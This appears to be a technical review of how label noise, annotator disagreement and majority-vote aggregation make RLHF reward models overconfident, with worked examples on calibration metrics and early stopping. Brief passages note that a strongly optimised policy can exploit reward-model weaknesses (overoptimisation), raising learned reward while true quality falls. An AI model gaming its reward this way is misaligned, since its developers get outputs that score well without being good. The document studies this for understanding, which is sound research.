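# Label noise, annotator disagreement and overconfidence in models trained on human preferences

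## Preference labels, reward models and what counts as overconfidence

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on human judgements. Human annotators compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the one they think is better. Each such record is a preference label. Developers use the labels to train a second model, the reward model, to score responses, and then adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. Annotators make mistakes, and they also disagree about what a good response is. A model trained on their labels can be more or less certain about what people prefer than their choices warrant.

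Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes three kinds of training that follow a language model's first training on large amounts of text. The first is instruction tuning, which uses example answers. The second is reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. The third has RLHF at its core. Preference labels cover qualities such as style, which have no answer key, so errors in the labels are hard to find.

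### One pair of responses, ten annotators

Suppose a user wants help with a note to a bereaved colleague, and a language model writes two drafts. Draft A is short and plain, and draft B is longer and warmer. Ten annotators read both, and seven choose A while three choose B.

If seven of ten annotators prefer A and three prefer B, few projects would keep all ten votes. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) points out that major public preference datasets hold either one annotator's label for each item or a single combined label. If the project asks one of the ten at random, the dataset records a win for A with probability 0.7 and for B with probability 0.3. If it asks all ten and takes the majority, the most common form of label aggregation, the dataset records a win for A and omits the three votes for B. That record is a hard label, which names a single winner.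 A soft label would keep each side's share of the votes, here 0.7 and 0.3. Even the soft label is an estimate, because with only ten votes, a 95% confidence interval for A's share in the wider population runs from about 40% to 89%.

The reward model comes next. It is usually a pretrained language model whose last layer developers have replaced with one that outputs a single number. To connect scores with votes, most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, which makes the probability that A beats B depend only on the difference between their scores:

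P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

The function σ is the logistic function, and the difference r(A) − r(B) is the reward margin. Turned round, the formula gives the margin that matches a given probability p, as Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, write it:

r(A) − r(B) = ln(p / (1 − p))

For p = 0.7, the margin is ln(0.7 / 0.3), or 0.85. An even split gives a margin of 0, a 90% preference gives 2.20 and a 99% preference gives 4.60. Adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change the prediction, so scores of 100.85 and 100 make the same prediction as 0.85 and 0. For this reason, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) stress in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, that comparisons can identify only differences in reward.

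Training adjusts the scores to minimise the cross-entropy loss. For a pair with margin m, and a label q that gives the share of votes for A, the loss is

−q ln σ(m) − (1 − q) ln(1 − σ(m))

The slope of the loss with respect to the margin m is σ(m) − q, where q is the label. With the soft label q = 0.7, the slope reaches zero where σ(m) = 0.7, at a margin of 0.85. Ten separate records, seven for A and three for B, give a minimum at the same margin. With the majority label q = 1, the slope is negative everywhere, so no finite margin minimises the loss, which falls from 0.36 at a margin of 0.85 to 0.05 at 3 and 0.007 at 5. In practice, a pair's margin also depends on other pairs, because the reward model uses the same parameters for all of them, and similar pairs with other winners pull the margin back down.

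In the last step developers train the language model itself, which in this setting has the name policy. They look for the policy with the highest value of

average reward − β × KL(policy, reference policy)

The reference policy is an earlier version of the same model, and the KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities over responses have moved from it. Liu and colleagues explain that without this penalty, the policy can drift far from its starting point and exploit weaknesses of the reward model. A smaller β weakens the penalty and so strengthens the optimisation. At this stage the ten votes have become two scores, so the three votes for B affect the policy only if they made the margin between those scores smaller. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common alternative, trains the policy on the preference labels without a separate reward model.

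### What the three votes for B can mean

One of the three may have clicked the wrong button, or read only the first line of each draft. Such a vote is label noise because it differs from the one the same person would have given after judging carefully. Another may think a warmer note is better. Annotator disagreement covers any case in which people label the same item differently, whether from error or from differing views. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) reserves "noise" for unwanted variation that obscures an item's true label, and treats disagreement rooted in people's beliefs and experiences as signal. Noise can also occur without disagreement, as when ten annotators all fall for the same false claim.

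In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) use ideas from survey research to divide the causes of label variation more finely. Some items are ambiguous to everybody. Some annotators have stable habits, such as strictness, that affect all their labels. The same annotator can also be inconsistent across occasions because of fatigue or distraction. A fourth cause is that people hold different beliefs about which label is right. The researchers tested this scheme on 500 items from a sentence-reasoning task. Four annotators labeled the items and explained their labels, then judged the pooled answers, including their own, two months later. Departures from the consensus label varied most between items, less between annotators and least between occasions. The odds of a departure were about nine times as high for ambiguous items, but this figure is partly circular because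 the researchers identified ambiguity from the annotation patterns themselves.

Annotators may also vote without having an opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on sixty years of behavioural research in which people answer questions they have no opinion on, often to be polite or to avoid looking ignorant. When the team removed the most inconsistent annotators from their data, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Having fewer votes will itself flip some close majorities, but the average rating also moved by 13 points on a 100-point scale, so the inconsistent answers leaned in one direction. Ties can also be recorded as disagreement. Xu and colleagues note that annotators who all find two responses equally good agree with one another, but a form that forces a choice splits their votes.

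A single recorded vote cannot separate these cases, and adding more anonymous votes does not help. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that forced choices by unidentified annotators determine only the overall share on each side. Their formulas, applied to a population that splits 70 to 30, allow very different groups of people:

| Who the annotators are | Two different people disagree | One person, asked twice, gives different answers |
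|---|---|---|
| Everyone leans to A but picks B 30% of the time | 42% | 42% |
| 70% always pick A, 30% always pick B | 42% | 0% |
| 40% always pick A, 60% see no difference and pick at random | 42% | 30% |

The first two columns of a dataset drawn from these groups would look identical, and no test on such votes can reliably tell the groups apart. Asking each person the same question twice can. The rate at which different people disagree, minus the rate at which people contradict their own earlier answers, is exactly half the variance that comes from lasting differences between people. A gap of 12 points, as in the third group, could still come from a mixture of firm and wavering annotators, so the proof also requires a "no preference" option. It assumes that a person's two answers are independent given that person's leanings, which fails if the annotator remembers the first answer. The experiments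 use only simulated annotators.

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a result by Qin and colleagues that pairwise choices cannot identify the full range of types in a mixed population, which would require annotators to rank three or more responses. The Bradley–Terry formula has no term for who is judging, so it assigns all the groups in the table the same margin of 0.85.

### Calibration and how to score it

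A reward model is calibrated when its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. Among all the pairs where it gives one response a 70% chance of winning, it is calibrated at that level if that response wins 70% of the time. If the response wins only 60% of the time, the model is overconfident, meaning that its probabilities are more extreme than the frequencies.

The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). An evaluator sorts predictions into groups, or bins, of similar confidence and computes

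ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy in bin b − average confidence in bin b|

where n_b is the number of predictions in a bin and N the total. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 predictions have an average confidence of 0.90 and prove right 75% of the time, while the other 400 have a confidence of 0.60 and prove right 60% of the time. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0, or 0.09.

Preference datasets usually store the winning response first, so an evaluator who keeps that order will find that the first response wins every time. Shen and colleagues avoid this by counting each pair in both orders, which gives the same overall ECE as taking the larger of the two probabilities as the model's confidence.

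ECE has weaknesses even when every label is right. *CROWD-CALIBRATOR* (Khurana, Nalisnick and colleagues, 2024) notes that its value depends on the choice of bins. ECE also does not measure whether predictions are useful. A model that gives 50% to every pair has an ECE of zero if the responses are in random order. Proper scoring rules address this problem. A scoring rule is strictly proper if the expected penalty is lowest only when the forecast equals the true probability. The Brier score, which is the squared difference between forecast and outcome, is strictly proper. For the condolence notes, if 70% of annotators choose A, the expected Brier score is 0.21 for a forecast of 70%, 0.25 for 50% and 0.30 for 100%.

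Log loss is another strictly proper rule, and it is the same as the standard cross-entropy loss of the Bradley–Terry model. Predicting the true vote share therefore minimizes the loss when the model is trained on individual votes. When it is trained on majority labels, predicting the majority's choice with certainty minimizes the loss, because the majority's verdict on a given pair is always the same.

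### Calibrated to whom?

Whether a reward model counts as overconfident depends on the labels used to test it. Suppose people split 60 to 40 on every pair, and two reward models always favour the majority's choice, one with 60% confidence and the other with 100%. If the labels are majority votes, both models are always right, so the first is underconfident by 40 points and the second is perfectly calibrated. If each label is one randomly chosen person's vote, both models are expected to be right 60% of the time, which makes the first perfectly calibrated and the second overconfident by 40 points.

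Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, conclude from this kind of case that ECE against the majority is unsound wherever people really disagree. They tested an oracle that outputs the exact share of human votes for each answer on ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from another. The oracle's ECE was 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of RoBERTa, an ordinary language classifier. Its ECE was this high partly because ChaosNLI was built from items on which an earlier panel of five was split. But the oracle's ECE would be above zero on any data with disagreement, because its top answer always matches the majority, while its confidence is below 100% whenever anyone dissents.

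Instead of expected calibration error (ECE), Baan and colleagues measure the distance between the model's probabilities and the human vote shares on each item. Temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides a model's raw outputs by a constant to soften its probabilities, looks less effective by this measure. It cut RoBERTa's ECE from 0.14 to 0.03, but the average distance fell only from 0.26 to 0.22, and fewer items than before had a near-perfect match. The measure needs many votes for each item, which few datasets have. Baan and colleagues also concede that it treats careless annotators' votes as genuine judgments and that one vote share can hide distinct subgroups of annotators.

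Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, accept the criticism of majority labels but keep ECE. They compute it against labels drawn at random from individual annotators because, they argue, someone who uses a model meets one judgement at a time. In a toy problem with three clusters of points, they gave the middle cluster labels that split 70 to 30 and trained a small network on the majority labels. Temperature scaling fitted to majority labels lowered the network's ECE against those labels from 3.25% to 1.11%, but raised its ECE against individual labels from 6.26% to 9.64%. They got better results when they fitted the correction to individual labels.

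Their version of ECE avoids the oracle objection because a model that outputs the true vote shares now scores zero. But it is still an average, so a model that gives 70% both to an item that splits 90 to 10 and to one that splits 50 to 50 also scores zero, though it is 20 points off on each. The item-by-item distance detects this error, as do proper scoring rules, which Tao and colleagues report alongside ECE. A practical advantage of the individual target for preference data is that, given enough items, it needs only one randomly chosen annotator for each. Calibration error from a dataset with one annotator per item is therefore a different quantity from error measured on majority labels, and the two are not comparable even for the same reward model.

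A claim that a reward model is overconfident can be tested only against a stated target, and neither the vote share nor the majority label is the right target for every purpose. Suppose draft A gets seven of ten votes and draft B gets three. If all three votes for B were mistakes, careful judges would unanimously choose A, and a model that gives A close to 100% would match them but look overconfident against the recorded votes. If the three votes reflect a lasting preference for warmth, 70% describes the population better, and scoring against the majority label would hide a more confident model's error. The right target therefore depends on why the annotators disagreed, which can't be determined from anonymous votes.

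### Three meanings of "more training"

Researchers also use "more training" and "scale" for changes to different parts of the pipeline. One such change is making more passes over the same preference labels. With enough passes, a large reward model can fit every label, including the wrong ones, which theorists call interpolation. Many developers stop well before that point. For example, *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) trained its reward model for a single pass.

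Shen and colleagues compared reward models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters on the same datasets. A larger model can be better or worse calibrated, because extra parameters can help it recognise which kinds of response pairs people disagree on but can also help it memorise individual labels.

Optimising the policy more strongly does not change the labels or the reward model. Developers can do this by lowering β or training the policy for longer. They can also use best-of-n sampling, which needs no further training: the language model writes n responses and the system keeps the one with the highest score. The policy can then put nearly all its probability on drafts like A, even where the reward model correctly gives A a 70% chance of being preferred. Past some point, the learned reward keeps rising while the true quality of the responses falls, which is called overoptimisation. In DPO,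 one network learns directly from the labels, so extra training passes and a smaller β both affect the policy, and an experiment that changes them together cannot separate their effects.

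## Theory: training on majority votes

A hypothetical dataset contains thousands of pairs like the two condolence notes, and in each pair 70% of people would choose the shorter draft. For every pair, the developers pick a new panel of annotators at random and record only the majority's choice. A panel of three chooses the shorter draft if all three members prefer it, which has probability 0.7³ = 0.343, or if exactly two do, which has probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441. The shorter draft is therefore the recorded choice in about 78.4% of pairs, although only 70% of people prefer it.

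For a panel with an odd number of members m, and a share p of people who prefer response A, the general formula is

P(majority prefers A) = Σ C(m, k) p^k (1 − p)^(m − k), summed over k from (m + 1)/2 to m

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k members out of m. Larger panels push the result further towards certainty:

| Share of people who prefer A | A wins a vote of 3 | A wins a vote of 5 | A wins a vote of 25 |
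|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 65% | 68% | 85% |
| 70% | 78% | 84% | 98% |
| 90% | 97% | 99% | more than 99.99% |

A reward model trained on these labels minimises its loss by predicting how often each kind of response wins in the data. With panels of 25, it gives the shorter draft a 98% chance of winning and a margin of 4.03. Trained on individual votes, it would give 70% and 0.85. The model is perfectly calibrated for panels of 25 but overconfident by 28 percentage points about individual people. More data does not reduce this overconfidence, because extra pairs only make the estimate of 98% more precise. The calculation assumes that the model learns what similar pairs have in common rather than memorising each pair's majority label.

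*Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) explicitly describes its baseline, a text classifier built on the language model BERT, as one that outputs the probability of the majority label. If developers instead ask one randomly chosen annotator about each pair, the formula for a panel of one gives p itself, and the distortion disappears.

The figures in the table also depend on whether panel members vote independently and whether the same people label every pair. The survey *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) points out that majority voting implicitly assumes equally reliable and independent annotators. If panel members copied one another, 25 votes would carry no more information than one, and the shorter draft would win about 70% of the labels. If the same five people labelled the whole dataset and each had a fixed taste, their majority would choose the same way on every such pair.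 The model would then learn a probability of 0% or 100%, whatever the wider population preferred.

### A linear model with m annotators

A real reward model has to fit many kinds of pairs at once, with splits of 55 to 45 as well as 95 to 5. Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022), in *How many labelers do you have?*, worked out what majority labels do in a simple version of this problem. Each item has a list of numerical features x, and m annotators label it independently. In the basic version, each annotator gives the first of two possible labels with probability

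σ(⟨θ*, x⟩)

where σ is the logistic function, θ* is a list of weights, and ⟨θ*, x⟩ is the weighted sum of the features. The formula becomes the Bradley–Terry model if a response's reward is a weighted sum of its features and x is the difference between the features of two responses.

In the model, all annotators share the same weights. On any item, each is more likely than not to give the same label as the others, and they disagree only by chance. The model therefore cannot represent an annotator who reliably prefers the warmer note when most people prefer the shorter one.

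The weights θ* form a vector with a direction and a length. The direction determines which label is more likely for each item. The length multiplies every margin, so it determines how confident the predictions are. Cheng and colleagues define one error measure for each purpose:

- Classification error is the distance between the true and estimated directions, ‖u* − û‖, where u* and û are the two vectors scaled to length 1.
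- Calibration error is the distance between the full vectors, ‖θ* − θ̂‖.

A model whose parameter vector has the right direction but five times the right length has no classification error, because it always picks the more likely winner. But it predicts 99% when the true preference is 70%.

They compare two ways to train on n items. Both use logistic regression, which minimises the log loss. One averages the loss over all n × m labels, and the other takes a majority vote on each item and averages over the n results. With enough items, the all-labels method recovers θ* exactly, so it is calibrated. The majority method finds the right direction but the wrong length. When the features follow a normal distribution, the length it finds is the value of t that solves

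E[ |Z| / (1 + exp(t|Z|)) ] = E[ |Z| × (1 − ρ(t*|Z|)) ]

Here Z is an item's position along the true direction, t* is the true length, and ρ is the binomial probability that the majority picks the likelier label. The left side averages the probability the model gives the less likely label, and the right side averages the probability that the majority picks that label. Both averages give more weight to items far from an even split. The majority of a larger panel picks the less likely label less often, so the right side shrinks and t must grow to keep the two sides equal.

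For a large panel of m annotators, the equation gives a length of about 0.91√m times the true length. With 25 annotators the multiplier is about 4.5, which raises the margin for a 70% preference from 0.85 to 3.8 and the predicted preference to 98%, in line with the binomial calculation.

The square root arises because, in a panel of m people, the share of votes for A is typically within about 1/√m of the share in the population. The majority vote is therefore uncertain only when the population is about that close to an even split. As m grows, the recorded labels switch from mostly B to mostly A over a narrower range of margins, so the fitted logistic curve becomes steeper by a factor of about √m.

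Majority labels are also less informative than the full set of labels about the direction of the weight vector. Only about one item in √m has a majority verdict that is in real doubt, and the other items provide little information about where the boundary lies. The variance of the estimated direction falls like 1/(nm) with all the labels and like 1/(n√m) with majority labels. Moving from one annotator per item to 25 therefore cuts the variance by a factor of 25 with all the labels, but only by a factor of roughly 5 with majority labels. The gap is smaller when most items are close calls and larger when few are. With very few close calls, a straight boundary can separate the majority labels perfectly, and logistic regression then has no finite solution because scaling up the separating weights always lowers the loss.

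### Why the panel's doubt is hard to recover

A developer who knows the panel size and the shape of the probability curve can use the binomial formula to estimate individual preferences from majority votes. If A wins 84% of votes by panels of five, about 70% of people prefer A. But the developer can't infer the panel size from the majority labels alone. A would win about 78% of votes if 70% of people preferred it and panels had three members, or if 58% preferred it and panels had 25.

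Cheng and colleagues prove more generally that, for any length of the weight vector and any panel size, some probability curve generates exactly the same distribution of majority labels. No training method can distinguish these alternatives using only the majority labels, however many items it has.

If a dataset keeps only the majority vote, adding annotators makes confidence harder to estimate, even for a developer who knows both the panel size and the curve. Nearly unanimous verdicts reveal almost nothing about how strong the underlying preference was. With normally distributed features, the lowest achievable variance for the length grows in proportion to √m.

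### Tests on photographs

Cheng and colleagues tested these predictions on image data, which had datasets with many labels per item. The first dataset, BlueBirds, has 108 photographs of two similar species, the indigo bunting and the blue grosbeak. Workers on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk supplied 39 labels for each photograph. Cheng and colleagues used a pretrained image network to turn each photograph into 25 features, then fitted both kinds of logistic regression with panels of 1 to 35 annotators. They repeated the experiment 100 times. To assess calibration, they compared the predicted log-odds with the log-odds of the annotators' actual vote share on photographs left out of training.

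With more annotators, both methods got better at predicting individual labels. The all-labels method was significantly better at classification and calibration. Part of the majority method's calibration error may come from the small sample. Each model had about 97 training photographs and 25 features, so the majority labels may have been close to perfectly separable, which alone would inflate the weights.

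The second dataset, CIFAR-10H, has 10,000 small photographs in ten classes, with about 50 labels per photograph. More than 80% of the photographs had unanimous labels, and the two methods performed about equally on the full dataset. The researchers then kept only the 441 photographs on which at most 90% of annotators agreed. On this subset, with panels of up to 45, extra annotators improved the majority method less than the all-labels method. The overconfidence to expect from majority labels in a preference dataset therefore depends on how many of its pairs divide people.

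For a larger test, they simulated annotators for the 60,000 photographs of the original CIFAR-10 dataset. They drew the labels from a trained network's predicted probabilities and varied the annotators' accuracy. The median accuracy was 10.5% in one setting, barely above the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes, and 42% in another. This test included two more elaborate ways to combine votes. Dawid–Skene, a method from 1979, estimates each annotator's error rates together with the true labels, and GLAD also estimates how difficult each item is.

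Training on all the labels gave the lowest error on new photographs. Dawid–Skene and GLAD did better than a simple majority vote, and better still when training used their estimated probabilities instead of a single winning label. The setup favours the all-labels method because the simulated annotators follow the exact formula that this method assumes. The comparison covers only classification error, so it does not test the √m prediction about confidence.

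### Where majority votes do better

The all-labels method is calibrated only if the assumed probability curve is right. Suppose every annotator clicks at random on one item in five. Then no annotator's chance of choosing A can exceed 90%, however much better A is, while the logistic curve approaches 100%. Cheng and colleagues show that with a wrong curve, the all-labels method generally converges to the wrong length. Beyond some point, adding annotators to each item also stops reducing the variance of its estimated direction. The majority method keeps improving at its slower rate, because the side that most people favour does not depend on the exact shape of the curve.

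This robustness applies only to the direction. The length still grows like √m under a wrong curve, so majority labels remain dependable for learning which response usually wins but poor for learning by how much. Cheng and colleagues also describe a method that avoids the trade-off by first estimating the curve, or each annotator's reliability, from the data and then refitting the model on all the labels. If those estimates are accurate enough, the variance again falls like 1/(nm).

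The case for aggregation is stronger when a question has one right answer. *To Aggregate or Not?* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) uses the same binomial formula but treats minority votes as errors. If each annotator is wrong 30% of the time, a majority of three is wrong 21.6% of the time and a majority of five 16.3%. If each is wrong 20% of the time, a majority of three is wrong 10.4% of the time. Raising A's share of the labels from 70% to 78% by majority vote therefore improves them if the minority misread the question, but distorts them if the minority really prefers B.

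Wei and colleagues examine whether a classifier is more accurate when trained on majority votes or on each annotator's separate label. Majority voting leaves fewer wrong labels, but separate labels give the model more labels to learn from. Comparing upper bounds on the error of each method, they conclude that separate labels are preferable when annotators are often wrong or few in number, and that majority voting becomes preferable as the number of annotators grows. Upper bounds describe the worst case, so the method with the lower bound can still do worse on a particular dataset.

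Their tests on human labels support only part of this. CIFAR-10N has three labels per photograph, about 18% of them wrong. Networks trained on it with the standard loss reached 89.77% accuracy with separate labels and 89.52% with majority labels. Wei and colleagues count this as a win for separate labels, but their own significance test gives p = 0.71, so the data show no reliable difference. On CIFAR-10H, where fewer than 10% of labels are wrong, majority voting did better in most settings:

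| Labels per photograph (CIFAR-10H, standard loss) | Accuracy with majority labels | Accuracy with separate labels |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80.69% | 79.65% |
| 9 | 80.73% | 80.91% |
| 15 | 81.37% | 81.07% |
| 25 | 81.79% | 80.78% |
| 49 | 81.66% | 80.81% |

For 15 or more labels, the advantage across three loss functions was statistically significant (p < 0.001). Wei and colleagues did not measure calibration.

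Cheng and colleagues got the opposite result on photographs from the same dataset, but they kept only the 441 most disputed ones and scored each prediction against individual annotators' labels, while Wei and colleagues used the full range and scored against the correct class. In their theory, Wei and colleagues also assume that the error rate depends only on an item's true class, so a clear photograph of a cat gets as many wrong labels as a blurred one, whereas Cheng and colleagues assume that disagreement is concentrated on items near the boundary between classes. This helps explain why Wei and colleagues recommend aggregation when noise is low, while Cheng and colleagues find that it does the most harm when items near the boundary are rare.

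*The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift* (Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues, 2025) gives conditions under which a simple majority vote recovers the true label as well as any method could. The conditions limit how noisy the annotators can be for a given mix of classes. They concern the accuracy of the chosen labels, and meeting them does not ensure that a model trained on those labels is calibrated.

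When a question has one right answer, the raw vote share can be underconfident. If annotators are each independently right 70% of the time, about 70% of a very large panel will vote for the right answer, but the majority will almost always be right. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (Singer, Arab and colleagues, 2026) proves that as panels grow, vote shares become calibrated against the truth only if the annotators' average accuracy is 100%. Across the paper's 39 datasets of human labels, vote shares were underconfident, with an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 12.0%, while Dawid–Skene was overconfident, with an average ECE of 13.6%. Shared mistakes could explain Dawid–Skene's overconfidence, since the method treats annotators' errors as independent and so counts repeated mistakes as separate evidence.

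Evaluating a calibrated model against majority labels can also make it look overconfident. For example, a model might give its answers 90% confidence and be right 90% of the time. If each member of a five-person panel is right 70% of the time, the panel's majority vote agrees with 83.7% of the model's right answers and 16.3% of its wrong ones. Overall agreement is 0.9 × 0.837 + 0.1 × 0.163, or about 77%, so the model looks overconfident by 13 percentage points. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) proves that this kind of mismatch disappears at every confidence level only if the panel never errs. A larger test set does not remove the mismatch. The proof assumes that the panel's mistakes are unrelated to the model's prediction once the true answer is known.

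### From linear models to large networks

With unlimited data, any sufficiently flexible network trained on majority labels will learn the probability that a panel chooses A, so the central claim about these labels does not require a linear model. For the √m rule and the guarantee about direction, Cheng and colleagues also assume that all annotators share one set of weights, that an item's position along the true direction is independent of its other features, and that the number of features stays fixed while the number of items grows. A large language model learns its own features and has billions of parameters, so these results are not guaranteed to hold for one.

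Majority votes do not follow the Bradley–Terry model even when individual votes do. Suppose that 70% of people prefer A to B and 70% prefer B to C. The Bradley–Terry model adds the log-odds of these two preferences and predicts that 84.5% prefer A to C. With panels of five, A wins the majority vote against B in 83.7% of panels, and B beats C equally often. Adding those log-odds predicts that A beats C in 96.3% of panels, but the true figure is 97.1%. The true log-odds are about 0.2 higher than the prediction with panels of five, and more than 2.5 higher with panels of 25. A reward model that assigns one score to each response therefore cannot match all three majority-vote rates.

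Majority voting also increases some margins by a larger factor than others. With panels of 25, the margin for a 60% preference grows by a factor of 4.2, for a 70% preference by 4.8 and for a 90% preference by 7.1. In the linear model, the fitted length is a compromise between these factors. A flexible network could learn each factor separately, and dividing all its margins by a single number would then leave some predictions too confident and others too cautious.

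The assumption of a fixed number of features matters most for large networks. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that datasets with very many features are often perfectly separable, as is common in modern machine learning, and that their calculations do not apply to such data. Even when a network can fit every pair separately, split votes on a pair keep its best-fitting margin finite, whereas a single majority label does not.

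## Theory: training too long on noisy labels

Training always ends before the margin becomes infinite, so the finished reward model's confidence on a pair with one recorded winner depends on how fast the margin grows and when the developers stop training.

### How fast one margin grows

Suppose a network can change the margin m of one pair of condolence notes without affecting any other pair. Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly moves the margin a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. With a single label for draft A, the slope of the loss is σ(m) − 1, so the margin grows at the rate

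dm/dt = 1 − σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e^m)

where t is the training time, meaning the number of steps multiplied by the step size. Starting from a margin of zero, the solution is

m + e^m = 1 + t

After long training, e^m is much larger than m, so the margin is roughly ln t and the probability left for draft B is roughly 1/t. If the model trains on all ten votes, seven for A and three for B, the margin grows at a rate of 0.7 − σ(m) and levels off at ln(7/3), about 0.85.

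| Training time t | Margin with one label for A | Predicted preference for A | Margin with a 7–3 split | Predicted preference for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 61% | 0.18 | 54% |
| 10 | 2.18 | 90% | 0.76 | 68% |
| 100 | 4.57 | 99% | 0.85 | 70% |
| 1,000 | 6.90 | 99.9% | 0.85 | 70% |

The margin grows equally fast whether or not the single label is typical, so a network that fits every pair separately becomes as certain about the roughly 30% of single votes for draft B as about the votes for draft A.

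The same formula gives the best time to stop training. On pairs where 70% of people agree, a second randomly chosen annotator matches the recorded vote with probability 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%. With only the one label as evidence, the network's best prediction for the second vote is therefore 58% for the recorded winner, a margin of 0.32, which training reaches at t = 0.7. By t = 100, the expected log loss on the second vote is 1.93, compared with 0.69 for predicting 50% for every pair. On pairs where 90% of people agree, the second annotator matches the first 82% of the time, and the best stopping time is 5.1. No single stopping time is best for both kinds of pair, and calculating the best time for either kind requires knowing how people split.

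### Logistic regression with more features than labels

Real networks cannot set each margin separately, because all pairs share the same parameters. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, study a linear model that shares its weights across items but still has enough of them to fit every label. Each item's features follow a normal distribution. Its label comes from the logistic formula with a true weight vector w*, as if one randomly chosen person had voted. Two conditions define the case of interest:

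- The true margins are moderate in size, so the labels are partly random and no rule could predict all of them.
- The features vary in at least as many independent directions as there are training items, which makes the model overparameterised. Some weight vector then fits every training label, including those that went against the odds.

The noise in this model is the randomness of drawing one vote from a split population. The mathematics is the same for a careless click and a sincere minority vote, as long as the overall probabilities still follow the logistic formula.

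Wu and colleagues define calibration error as

E[(p(x) − P(y = 1 | x))²]

where p(x) is the model's predicted probability for an item and P(y = 1 | x) is the true one. Unlike the expected calibration error (ECE), this measure compares the two probabilities item by item.

If gradient descent runs forever, the direction of the weight vector converges while its length grows without limit. Every prediction therefore approaches 0% or 100%. The true probabilities lie in between, so the calibration error stays above a positive constant however large the dataset is. The model also becomes nearly certain of the wrong answer on some new items, so its expected log loss (the logistic risk) grows without limit. Wu and colleagues prove this for any limiting direction, including the correct one, so the growth in length is enough to make the model miscalibrated.

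Early stopping works because gradient descent starts from zero and lengthens the weights gradually. Suppose training stops at the first step where the training loss is as low as that of any chosen comparison vector u. The proof shows that one step earlier, the weights were no farther from u than u is from zero, so at most twice as long as u. Wu and colleagues choose u to contain the most important components of w*, and include more of them as the dataset grows. The log loss on new data then approaches its lowest possible value. Calibration error is at most half the excess, so it approaches zero too.

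A simulation with 1,000 training items and 2,000 features illustrates the result. The variance of the features falls off as 1/i², where i is the feature's rank, and only the first 100 features have any true effect on the label. The true margins have a standard deviation of about 1.3, and a margin of that size corresponds to a split of 78 to 22. The log loss and error rate on new data are close to their best possible values if training stops at the right time, and both rise as the model comes to fit all the training labels. The plots do not show calibration error.

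Fitting every label can also hurt accuracy. For one class of problems, Wu and colleagues prove that any model that fits all n training labels has an error rate that exceeds the best possible by at least a constant times 1/√(ln n). Halving that bound requires raising n to the fourth power, for example from a thousand items to a trillion. Gradient descent with early stopping needs far fewer items, and the number grows only polynomially with the accuracy required.

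In *Minimax Optimal Early-Stopped Gradient Descent for Gaussian Mixture Classification*, Buna, Liu and Rebeschini (2026) extend the accuracy result to labels that flip at random with a fixed probability. They prove that for several common feature distributions, no method can improve on early stopping by more than a constant factor. Their theorems cover only accuracy. Wu and colleagues' calibration guarantee requires labels that follow the logistic formula, which flipped labels no longer do.

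Instead of stopping early, a developer can keep the weights short by adding a penalty on their squared length to the loss and training to convergence. Wu and colleagues show that if the penalty's strength is the inverse of the training time, the early-stopped weights are between 0.585 and 3.415 times as long as the penalised ones, and the two weight vectors point within 45 degrees of each other.

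### One comparison against a thousand

*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives an example with three responses to one prompt. The true rewards are 1, 0 and 0, and votes follow the Bradley–Terry model, so the first response beats either of the others with probability 0.73. The dataset compares the first response with the second 1,000 times, but with the third only once.

The thousand comparisons put the first margin close to its true value of 1, with a standard error of about 0.07. The single comparison sends the other margin to plus infinity with probability 73% and to minus infinity with probability 27%. Either way, the fitted model predicts certainty where the true preference is 73%, so its expected loss on new votes is infinite. If the margin goes to minus infinity, the model also gives the third response the highest score. A policy that maximised this score with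 no KL penalty would always produce the third response, and its true reward would be 0 instead of 1.

In theory, such errors normally disappear with more data if each pair's share of the comparisons stays fixed. Zhu and colleagues instead let the rare pair become rarer as the dataset grows, so that it gets one comparison on average. It gets exactly one about 37% of the time, and that comparison's label is wrong 27% of the time, so the probability that the pair has a single, wrong label is about 10%. They prove that for any dataset size above 500 comparisons, there is a problem with three responses where the excess loss is arbitrarily large with probability at least 9%.

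They also explain why very short training avoids the problem. If all scores start equal, then after one step of gradient descent each score is proportional to the response's wins minus its losses. Suppose the first response wins 731 of its 1,000 comparisons with the second and loses its only comparison with the third. The three responses then have net wins of 461, −462 and 1. If the step size sets the margin between the first two responses to 1, the margin between the first and third is 460/923, or 0.50, so the model predicts a 62% preference for the first over the third. If the first response had won its comparison with the third, the prediction would still be 62%.

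A one-step score is otherwise a poor measure of quality because it depends on how often a response is compared. A response that wins 60 of 100 comparisons has 20 net wins and outscores one that wins 9 of 10, which has 8. Stopping after one step prevents false certainty about rare comparisons, but it also leaves good responses with low scores if annotators seldom saw them.

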